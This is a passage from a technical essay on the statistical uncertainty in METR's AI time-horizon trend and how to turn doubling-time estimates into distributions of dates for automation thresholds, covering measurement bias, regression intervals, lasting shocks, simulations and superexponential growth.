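The errors so far concern how many minutes a task takes people. Another source of uncertainty is how much harder a task becomes for AI with each extra minute. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty largely from which models passed it, then fitted a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty. The curve is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes, as described earlier, and close to straight elsewhere.

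A very small improvement takes a model across the flat stretch and adds 3.9 doublings to its horizon. At 131 days per doubling, that is 17 months of trend. Horizons within the flat stretch are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in a model's estimated ability moves its horizon a long way. Six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, have METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The flexible curve changed their horizons substantially, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. It made almost no difference to the strongest models.

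Trend lines from 2023 onward start with models in this range, so the slopes are less certain than the bootstrap implies. GPT-4's measured horizon is 3.5 minutes. If the true value is seven minutes, just above METR's interval, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is 179 days instead of 151. Starting the trend line at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a one-hour horizon, avoids the flat stretch but leaves only nine months of data and 2.4 doublings.

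Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that is not expressed in hours. After rescaling, these scores account for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons and match them better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's straight line may therefore be a good record of steady growth in ability, while converting that ability into hours is less reliable.

A forecast depends on the conversion holding from today's horizon to the threshold. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same straight-line relationship. Even if the rate of AI progress stays the same, horizons will grow faster if the conversion curve flattens again at 100 hours and more slowly if it steepens. Today's interval for the doubling time doesn't reflect either possibility.

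### Errors that grow with task length

A bias that grows with task length, unlike random noise or a constant bias, can change the slope considerably because newer models' horizons depend on longer tasks.

Suppose the measured time horizon rises from 9.4 minutes to 40 hours in 32 months, which is eight doublings at four months each. If the human times are correct for the short tasks but twice as long as they should be for 40-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, the true horizon has risen only to 20 hours. That is seven doublings in 32 months, or 4.6 months each.

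The measured trend reaches a threshold of 160 hours in eight months. The true trend starts one doubling lower and grows more slowly, so it takes 13.7 months. For a threshold of 40,960 hours, the true trend takes 50 months instead of the measured trend's 40. The lower starting point adds about 4.6 months in both cases. The slower growth adds about one month for the near threshold and nearly six for the distant one.

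More generally, if a trend covers n measured doublings and the bias grows by a factor of B from one end to the other, then:

true doubling time = measured doubling time × n / (n − log₂ B)

The same bias therefore distorts a short trend more than a long one. The table shows the effect on three trends, each drawn through just two models. In every row, the human times are correct at the older model's horizon and wrong by a factor of two at the newer model's.

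| Trend | Measured doublings | Measured doubling time | If long tasks' times are twice too long | If long tasks' times are half what they should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to o3 | 11.7 | 193 days | 211 days | 178 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 151 days | 179 days | 131 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 | 113 days | 193 days | 80 days |

Researchers at METR have disagreed about how much these measurement errors matter. In the January note on the method's limitations, one researcher who helped write the 2025 paper argued that the suite's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error correlated with length would not change the doubling time much. Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines. If METR systematically misjudges their lengths, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

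Both are right, but about different trends. A twofold bias changes the doubling time measured over six years by less than 10%, but it could account for the whole speed-up measured over 2025 alone. Correcting for it would give a 2025 doubling time of 193 days, which is no faster than the long-run rate. Many forecasters prefer the recent, faster trend, which is more sensitive to this error.

METR estimated the lengths of 26 of the 31 longest tasks. If the errors in those estimates are independent, they largely average out, leaving a typical error of about 23% for the group as a whole. A twofold bias is possible, but only if the researchers erred in the same direction on most of the tasks, which people estimating unfamiliar long projects could easily do. The eight-hour cap is mild evidence against a large overestimate, although it doesn't rule out METR having recorded a two-hour task as six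 hours.

Measured times can also be biased. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it did, the other baseliners would have taken longer on the long tasks than the measured times show. The newest horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

Poor motivation would have the opposite effect, if people paid to spend a day on a task work less efficiently than they would on their own projects. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers what would happen if well-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The post defines the horizon differently, based on where AI and human performance cross, and on that measure Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 36 minutes. Even so, the projected date for human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026.

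Similar trends on other benchmarks are not strong evidence against a bias of this kind. A critic of METR's chart, replying to readers at the AI news site Transformer, noted that many of those benchmarks also rely on task lengths that annotators guessed, so they could share the same error.

More human baselines would help settle the question. Given Barry's noise figures, one successful attempt at each of the 26 estimated tasks would probably be enough to detect a twofold bias in the estimates. That would take at least 200 hours of skilled work if the estimates are about right, and more if some people fail. These baselines would not show whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks. Testing that requires records of who attempted what, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the necessary data.

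## Converting a doubling time into a distribution of dates

The time to reach a threshold is the doubling time D multiplied by n, the number of doublings remaining. Both are uncertain in METR's figures, so a forecaster has to combine the two uncertainties to get a range of dates.

### The variance of the wait

If the errors in D and n are independent, the variance of the wait is:

Var(D × n) = E[D]² Var(n) + E[n]² Var(D) + Var(D) Var(n)

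Here E means the average value and Var the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

The term E[D]² Var(n) comes from miscounting the doublings, each of which costs an average doubling time. With a fixed threshold, the only source of this error is the starting horizon, so the term represents the level error. (An uncertain threshold would increase it.)

The term E[n]² Var(D) is the variance due to uncertainty in the doubling time, D, and it grows with the square of the expected number of doublings, E[n]. The last term, Var(D) Var(n), is the extra variance from being uncertain about both D and n, and it is usually very small.

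A doubling time that is 10% too short makes the forecast wait 10% too short, whether the wait is one year or ten. By contrast, the error in the horizon expected on a fixed date compounds. With a doubling time of 107 days instead of 161, the expected horizon is about four times as long after 651 days and about 80 times as long after 2,033 days.

### A worked example

The example uses METR's TH1.1 figures. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025 and has a horizon of 320 minutes (170 to 729). It uses the doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days (107 to 161).

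Two example thresholds are 167 hours, the working month that Kwa and colleagues use, and 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of one person's full-time work.

| | 167 hours | 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings to go | 5.0 | 15.5 |
| Wait at 131 days per doubling | 650 days | 2,030 days |
| Central crossing date | September 2027 | June 2031 |
| Wait if only D varies (107 to 161 days) | 532 to 800 days | 1,660 to 2,500 days |
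| The same range as dates | May 2027 to February 2028 | June 2030 to September 2032 |
| Wait if only the starting horizon varies | 495 to 770 days | 1,880 to 2,150 days |

The interval for the starting horizon covers 2.1 doublings, which corresponds to a range of about 275 days in the forecast date for either threshold. Uncertainty in the doubling time contributes slightly less for the near threshold (268 days) but about three times as much for the far one (840 days).

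For a roughly normal distribution, dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard deviation. That makes 13.8 days for D and 0.54 doublings for n, and the formula then gives:

| Source of error | Standard deviation, 167 hours | Standard deviation, 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 70 days | 70 days |
| Doubling time | 68 days | 214 days |
| Both at once | 7 days | 7 days |
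| Total | 98 days | 225 days |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the rows, so it is smaller than their plain sum. Uncertainty in the starting horizon accounts for about half of the variance for a threshold of 167 hours and a tenth for one of 250,000 hours. With these figures, the errors from the starting horizon and the growth rate are equal for a threshold about 5.1 doublings away. Better measurements of the newest models would therefore narrow forecasts most for nearby thresholds, while a better estimate of the growth rate would help most for distant ones.

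A more recent starting point can make the forecast less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra. Starting from that model makes both crossing dates about 77 days earlier. But the interval for its horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, so uncertainty in the starting horizon alone now spreads each crossing date over 477 days.

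Faisal gives a 40-hour horizon for November 2026, doubling about every 110 days, which provides a partial check on the trend. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days starting from Opus 4.5, it would have reached 36 hours by 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update. The two horizons are close, although they come from different task suites.

Recalculated from the November figures, the trend reaches 167 hours in July 2027, two months earlier than in the example above, and 250,000 hours in September 2030, nine months earlier. The faster doubling time explains nearly all of the shift in the 250,000-hour date. Faisal gives no interval for either November figure, so the calculation produces central dates but no range.

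### The crossing date as a ratio

Errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time are related because METR estimates both from the same models and tasks, but the calculation so far treats them as unrelated. If the measured horizons of the newest models are too long, for example, the estimated starting horizon will be too long and the estimated doubling time too short, and both errors make the forecast date too early.

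A forecaster can deal with this by working from the fitted line. If log₂ h = a + b × date, the line reaches the threshold H at:

crossing date = (log₂ H − a) / b

This is a ratio of two estimates whose errors are strongly linked. The intercept a is the line's height at date zero, usually near the start of the record, and a line that is too steep tends to start too low. Measuring from the middle of the record removes most of the link:

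crossing date = d̄ + (log₂ H − ȳ) / b

As before, d̄ is the average release date, and ȳ is the average of the models' log₂ horizons. The line always passes through the point (d̄, ȳ). An error in ȳ raises or lowers the whole line, and an error in b tilts it around that point. Under the usual regression assumptions, these two errors are uncorrelated.

The **delta method** turns these errors into an error in the date by treating the ratio as a straight line near the best estimate:

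SD(crossing date) ≈ D × √(Var(ȳ) + L² Var(b))

L is the time from d̄ to the crossing date. The expression under the square root is the variance of the line's height on that date, with height measured in doublings. Multiplying by D converts doublings into days.

METR's interval for the doubling time corresponds to growth of 2.79 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.29. If d̄ is in July 2024, halfway between the releases of the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and the line is as uncertain in November 2025 as Opus 4.5's own horizon, then the standard error of ȳ is about 0.36 doublings. The standard deviation of the crossing date is then 129 days for a threshold of 167 hours and 269 days for 250,000 hours. With independent errors, it is 98 and 225 days.

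The increase occurs because slope error in the regression starts to accumulate at the middle of the record, 16 months before the newest model, which is where it starts in the simple product. The regression line is therefore already uncertain when the forecast begins.

### Fieller's interval and the late tail

The delta method always gives a symmetric range, which is a poor fit for dates. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0.57 doublings a year faster or slower than 2.79. The faster rate shortens the doubling time by 22 days, to 109, but the slower rate lengthens it by 34 days, to 165. Over 15.5 doublings, the date moves about 350 days earlier or 520 days later than forecast, so the distribution of dates has a longer tail on the late side.

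**Fieller's interval**, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, contains every date on which the threshold falls inside a 95% band around the trend line. The band shows how high or low the line could be on each date. It widens with time, so the interval extends further after the date when the trend line itself crosses the threshold than before it.

| Method | 95% range, 167 hours | 95% range, 250,000 hours |
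|---|---|---|
| Delta method | December 2026 to May 2028 | January 2030 to November 2032 |
| Fieller's interval | February 2027 to July 2028 | April 2030 to April 2033 |

Fieller's interval is only slightly wider here, but both ends are two to five months later. The gap between the methods grows quickly as the slope becomes less certain. If the standard error of the slope were twice as large, Fieller's interval for 250,000 hours would run from about two years before the central date to nearly five years after it.

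If the slope's 95% interval includes zero, Fieller's interval has no finite upper end, because the data are consistent with a flat line that never reaches the threshold. METR's slope is more than nine standard errors above zero, so this isn't a problem for the trend since 2023, but it could be for a trend based on a few months of releases.

Uncertainty in the starting horizon skews the dates earlier, while uncertainty in the slope skews them later. Opus 4.5's interval extends further above the estimate than below it, so it could bring the crossing date forward by 156 days but delay it by only 120. For the 167-hour threshold, this roughly cancels the longer tail of late dates caused by the slope. For the 250,000-hour threshold, uncertainty in the slope has a much larger effect, so the late tail remains.

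### Scatter around the line

Some AI models are well ahead of the long-run trend or behind it. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the trend line (p = 0.006), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

METR's January figures allow a rough estimate of the scatter. A line through seven leading models, from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, also happens to have a doubling time of 131 days. Models typically fall about one doubling from that line. The four models from 2025 are all within half a doubling, while the first GPT-4 is 1.2 doublings above the line and GPT-4o is 1.5 below it. Those two have horizons in or near the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons are hard to estimate, so half a doubling may be a better guide to the scatter of future models.

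Scatter matters mainly for nearby thresholds. At 131 days per doubling, scatter of half a doubling has a standard deviation of about 65 days. Combining it with the regression uncertainty raises the total standard deviation from 129 to 145 days for the 167-hour threshold, and from 269 to 277 days for the 250,000-hour threshold. With a full doubling of scatter, the totals are 184 and 299 days.

The best available horizon also rises in steps. Eleven state-of-the-art models set the TH1.1 trend in the 986 days from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, with an average gap of 99 days. If a trend line crosses the threshold just after a release, the next leading model may be three months away, but a model well above the line could reach the threshold early. With these gaps and a scatter of half a doubling around the line, the first model reaches a threshold an average of about six weeks after the line does.

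### When shocks last

Treating scatter as temporary means assuming that progress returns to the same trend line after a good or bad year. Progress might instead continue from its new level, so that a lucky breakthrough brings all later milestones forward. The choice between these assumptions matters a great deal for long forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied this second kind of process using the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

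yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's shock. This model is a random walk with drift, so each shock permanently changes the level from which later progress continues.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects τ years ahead. The forecast will be wrong for two reasons. The estimate of μ is off, and that error grows with every year of the forecast. New shocks also accumulate, and they would do so even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. If K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the average squared error is:

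K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the last bracket, the τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term comes from the error in μ. The two are equal when τ = m, so with a six-year record, a misjudged growth rate adds more error than future shocks after six years. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for K also being an estimate. It doubles the squared error when m is 5, and the formula doesn't apply when m is 3 or less. The errors follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution.

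The next table gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting costs from past dates, using the five most recent yearly changes at each date, and comparing the forecasts with actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as predicted, once they allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs. The measured errors include those for some technologies whose trends had clearly changed.

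Forecasts are less accurate when good and bad years come in runs. If half of each shock carries over into the next period, the typical error in the examples below rises by about 30%.

The record of AI time horizons since 2023 contains fewer than three yearly changes, too few for the formula. Using three-month steps gives about 11 changes. The volatility K is harder to choose, because the measured horizons reflect both real shocks and measurement error. For transistors, K was about half the yearly rate of improvement (0.24 against 0.50), and for DNA sequencing the two were about equal (0.83 and 0.84). Technologies that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks.

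If AI horizons were steadier than either, with K at 0.7 doublings a year (a quarter of yearly growth), the formula would give a standard deviation of about 176 days for the 167-hour threshold and 421 days for 250,000 hours. If K were half of yearly growth, as it is for transistors, both standard deviations would double.

These shocks are a separate source of error from METR's choice of tasks. Combining the smaller figures with the regression's 129 and 269 days gives standard deviations of roughly 220 and 500 days. The 95% range for 250,000 hours is then more than five years wide, compared with 2.3 years when only the doubling time varies within METR's interval.

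Farmer and Lafond's evidence favours letting shocks last, but it can't settle how large K should be, because it is about costs, and mostly about technologies that improved far more slowly than AI horizons. They found that the random walk predicted costs more accurately than a line with temporary scatter, especially over short periods. They had to pool the technologies because the individual records, often only 15 or 20 points long, were too short for the usual statistical test of which model was right. METR has even less data, with 11 AI models. Farmer and Lafond also cite earlier studies in which ranges based on how well a model fitted past data turned out too narrow.

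Basing forecasts on a measure of progress other than time might not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, which assume that costs fall as an industry gains experience. The production-based forecasts did only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

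### A simulation

A simulation can include skewed horizons, uneven releases and lasting shocks, which are awkward to handle with formulas. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so a forecaster can start from METR's own bootstrap instead of an approximation.

1. Pick one bootstrap round at random. Fit the trend line to that round's horizons, and keep its slope and level together.
2. Draw one factor for errors in human times that affect every task equally, and multiply the whole line by it. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would shift the date by about 157 days in either direction. If long tasks may have a different bias from short ones, draw that as well and tilt the line.
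3. Draw release dates for future leading models, using the gaps between past releases as a guide.
4. Give each future model a horizon. Start from the line's height on the release date, add all the lasting shocks up to then, and add that model's own temporary scatter.
5. Record the release date of the first model to reach the threshold. If no model reaches it before the simulation ends, record the result as later than the end date.
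6. Repeat at least 10,000 times, sort the dates and read off the percentiles.

Discarding the runs that never reach the threshold is an easy mistake to make in step 5. It removes the slowest futures, which makes the median too early and the late tail too short.

A forecaster who has only the published interval for the doubling time, D, can replace step 1 with random draws. A normal distribution for the natural logarithm of D, with a standard deviation of about 0.104, fits METR's interval well because 131/107 is almost equal to 161/131. The forecaster then draws the line's level at the middle of the record, where the level is roughly independent of the slope.

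### Common mistakes

Drawing the slope and the level independently can make the range too narrow or too wide, depending on where the forecaster measures the level. This table uses the regression example from above, without scatter or lasting shocks:

| How the simulation draws slope and level | SD, 167 hours | SD, 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 129 days | 269 days |
| Independently, with the level at Opus 4.5 | 98 days | 225 days |
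| Independently, with the level at the first GPT-4 | 185 days | 324 days |

A line that is too steep is probably also too high by November 2025, and starting the simulation at Opus 4.5 ignores this. Steep lines also tend to be low at the first GPT-4. Starting there ignores that relationship, so the simulation includes many lines that are both high and steep and would fit the data badly.

Forecasters can also count the same task error twice. The bootstrap already allows for an unusually easy task suite, so adding a separate allowance for one inflates the spread. In the example, a second allowance as large as the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon would raise the standard deviation of the date for a 167-hour horizon from 129 to 147 days. The factor in step 2 should therefore cover only errors that the bootstrap leaves out, such as those from the choice of people who set the human times.

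Many forecasting tools ask for an 80% range, so METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, needs to be converted to about 115 to 150 days. Without the conversion, the simulation would treat 107 and 161 days as the 10th and 90th percentiles, making the doubling time look more uncertain than it is. The reverse mistake, entering an 80% range as a 95% one, makes a forecast look about a third more precise than it is.

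The interval for the trend line is narrower than the interval for the next model. On the date when the line is expected to reach 167 hours, the regression gives a 95% range of about 44 to 640 hours for the line's height. A model released that day could also be ahead of the trend or behind it, so with scatter of one doubling, its range would be about 25 to 1,120 hours. Testing more tasks would narrow the line's range, but even if the line were known perfectly, the model's horizon would be uncertain by a factor of nearly four in either direction.

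## Allowing for the trend's shape and the automation threshold

The calculations so far used a known threshold and a straight trend line through the models released since 2023. METR's confidence interval holds those choices fixed. Changing one of them can shift a distant crossing date by more than the full range of dates the interval gives.

### Which years to fit

The table applies METR's TH1.1 doubling times for three fitting periods to the worked example, which starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in November 2025.

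| Models fitted | Doubling time | 167 hours | 250,000 hours | Projected horizon, 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | July 2028 | April 2034 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | June 2031 | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | September 2029 | 89 hours |

The choice of period moves the forecast date for the 167-hour threshold by nearly 18 months and the date for the 250,000-hour threshold by more than four and a half years. Both spreads are about twice as wide as those from METR's interval for the 131-day trend.

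The last column extends the earlier check against Faisal's 40 hours to all three trends. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours by that date requires a doubling every 124 days, so the 131-day trend comes closest. However, the match could be due to a difference in level between the task suites.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues for using the recent data. METR had only six data points when it first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, but later models followed the faster trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The post says the likely cause is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that works best on problems whose solutions a program can check. AI companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for it.

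If that explanation is right, the fast trend is probably temporary. Companies can't keep multiplying the computing power they use for reinforcement learning once it takes up a large share of their total, and the post's author expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. Suppose horizons reached 40 hours in November 2026 and then went back to doubling every seven months. They would reach 167 hours in February 2028, about seven months later than at Faisal's 110 days per doubling, and 250,000 hours in March 2034, about three and a half years later.

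A commenter on the post also noticed that 50% and 80% horizons, which had previously moved together, diverged after o3. The 80% horizons returned to roughly their earlier growth rate, while the 50% horizons kept growing quickly. Part of the recent speed-up may be measurement error, because noisy human times and overly shallow success curves lengthen the newest 50% horizons and shorten the 80% ones.

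Estimates from short periods are also unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, TH1.1 gave 89 days for the two years combined.

The long record is less sensitive to measurement errors, and the January METR note's main author still stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. But according to the same note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the 2025 paper, doubling every three and a half months. The recent trend seems the better guide for a threshold two or three doublings away. A forecast for a threshold 12 doublings away has to allow for the chance that the fast period might end partway through.

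### Four shapes that fit equally well

A straight line is only one way to extend the data. The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* re-analyses TH1.1 with a Bayesian version of a model that exam boards have used since the 1960s. An exam has to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions that student happened to get. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

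ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − d)

In this equation, θ is the AI model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, plus a random amount for each task, because two one-hour tasks may not be equally hard. METR's method has no such random term. The Bayesian model estimates everything at once, including the path of ability over time, so the author could try different paths and compare them.

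The linear path corresponds to steady exponential growth in horizons, while the quadratic path accelerates. The power law can bend either way, though the fitted curve tended towards acceleration, and the saturating path levels off at a ceiling. When the four were compared on how well they predict results left out of the fit, their scores differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were nearly equally accurate. This is partly because all four share the same description of the tasks and differ only in how they connect the abilities of a small number of AI models.

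With the linear path, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The central estimate matches METR's 131 days. The author warns that the interval is too narrow, because the analysis treats human times as exact.

The paths separate once they leave the data:

| Path | One month: mean | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: mean | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
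| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

For the one-month threshold, the three mean dates are within ten months of each other, less than the linear path's 14-month interval. For the 125-year threshold, they are 31 months apart, slightly more than the linear path's 28-month interval. So the choice between these three shapes matters most for distant thresholds. Adding the saturating path matters for both thresholds, because it gives no date for either.

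The linear dates are about a year later than those in the worked example, even though the doubling time is the same. The gap is similar at both thresholds, so it must come from the level or the units. If a month in the post means every hour (about 730) instead of 167 working hours, that difference alone accounts for nine of the twelve months.

Adding older models did not settle which shape is right. A METR researcher suggested in the comments that the record back to 2019 would favour the linear path or a slightly accelerating power law. When the author added the older models, the scores came out even closer, within about three points. No smooth curve fitted the bend in the trend around 2024 well. METR separately objects to saturating curves because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. METR has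 also seen no sign of a slowdown.

### The argument over 80% horizons

The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because a very hard task can lower a strong model's chance of success by up to 80 points, while a very easy one can raise it by only 20. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post puts the typical horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal one at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

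METR staff replied that their method is closer to the marginal version. Because they fit each curve to all tasks, variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. For the newest model in the data, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, between the post's estimates of 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. The author conceded that METR doesn't compute the typical horizon, but doubted that it computes the marginal one either.

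A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that the post had mistaken errors in estimated task times for real differences in difficulty. Many long tasks have only an estimated human time, and a "ten-hour" task that really takes two hours will look surprisingly easy for its length. The statistician's model treated tasks with estimated times separately. That is a good reason to think five minutes is too short, and the tenfold claim looks doubtful.

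Even if the claim were right, the error it identifies would be a level error. Switching from typical to marginal horizons delays the linear path by 20 months at both thresholds. The author says the effect on timelines is no more than about a year. That is roughly true of the two accelerating paths, which are delayed by 10 to 14 months.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

**Superexponential growth** is growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a simple version, every doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If the first takes D, then n doublings take:

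wait = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is 0.9, five doublings take as long as 4.1 doublings at the initial pace, and 15.5 doublings take as long as about eight. The next table uses the worked example again, in which the first doubling takes 131 days.

| Each doubling takes | 167 hours | 250,000 hours | Projected horizon, 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | September 2027 | June 2031 | 36 hours |
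| 5% less | July 2027 | November 2029 | 40 hours |
| 10% less | May 2027 | October 2028 | 45 hours |
| 15% less | March 2027 | February 2028 | 52 hours |

The slowest and fastest rows give dates for 250,000 hours that are more than three years apart. After a year of growth, however, their horizons differ by a factor of less than 1.5, which is smaller than the uncertainty in any one model's horizon, so a forecaster has to choose the acceleration largely by judgement.

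Acceleration also changes which errors matter most. With 10% acceleration per doubling, METR's interval for the doubling time spreads the 250,000-hour date over about 435 days, roughly half the 840 days under steady growth. But changing the acceleration from 5% to 15% shifts the date by 635 days. Errors in today's measured horizon lose the most influence on the date. If the true horizon is half the measured one and today's doubling time is correct, the extra doubling comes at the end, when doublings take less than a month.

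If doubling times shrink by 10% per doubling, this version of the formula gives a total of only 1,310 days for infinitely many doublings, so the trend passes every finite threshold by June 2029. The Bayesian post tried a curve with this property and found that the date at which it became infinite depended almost entirely on the author's prior assumption and hardly at all on the data.

There are still reasons to expect some acceleration. The METR note accepts the argument that growth must eventually become superexponential, because an AI able to do all human intellectual work would have an infinite time horizon. This argument doesn't establish when that will happen. The note adds that changing a single acceleration parameter can move the AI Futures Project's date for the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

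The other reason is that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this feedback loop into stages: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The loop can weaken at the second stage if experiments need more computing power than a company has, even when labour is plentiful. It can also weaken if the best new algorithms only work at larger scales of training.

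Davidson was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the assessment concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

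The horizon data don't show a twofold speed-up either. TH1.1 gives 89 days per doubling since 2024. Twice that speed would be about 45 days, but Faisal's November figure is 110. The comparison is loose, because METR was assessing one company and the best models are hard to measure on any suite. But it is a reason not to rely on the Anthropic assessment alone to halve the doubling time in a horizon forecast.

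### Uncertain thresholds

Forecasters also have to decide which horizon counts as automation. Raising the threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which delays the forecast date by 654 days if each doubling takes 197 days, 435 days if it takes 131, and 296 days if it takes 89.

Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that the right threshold is within a factor of ten of the stated one, in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, this adds an error with a standard deviation of 222 days. Combining it with the regression errors from the previous section raises the total standard deviation from 129 to 257 days for a threshold of 167 hours, and from 269 to 349 days for 250,000 hours. For the 167-hour threshold, about three-quarters of the variance comes from not knowing where the threshold is. Further testing of AI models on the same kind of task will not reduce that part.

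The threshold matters less if the trend accelerates. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, raising the threshold from 250,000 to 2.5 million hours delays the forecast date by only 75 days.

Some researchers doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to automated research. All the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve other people. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person, so its measurements can't settle this. The website AI Productivity quotes Cotra as predicting horizons above 100 hours by the end of 2026, and as saying that at that scale "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down".

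Long tasks are also hard to define. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A task counts at its full length only if each step depends on the earlier ones, as when fixing one bug reveals the next. A research programme might take many years of work but contain very few tasks of this kind that last years.

Research requires several skills, and horizons differ greatly between them. The METR note puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software. If automation had to wait for a skill that far behind, it would be delayed by about five to seven doublings. Judgement may be such a skill. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows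 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own researchers' use of coding agents, found that high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

The threshold also depends on the reliability required. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the 98% horizon is about 90 times shorter than the 50% horizon. It would take 6.5 doublings to reach the current 50% horizon, or more than two years at 131 days per doubling. Nobody has measured such horizons directly. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

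### Horizons on real work

Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 compare benchmark-based 80% horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for the same models. He also estimated the best benchmark-based horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal figures are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes. The larger ratios compare the companies' results with the best model available anywhere, so they don't show that the gap widened.

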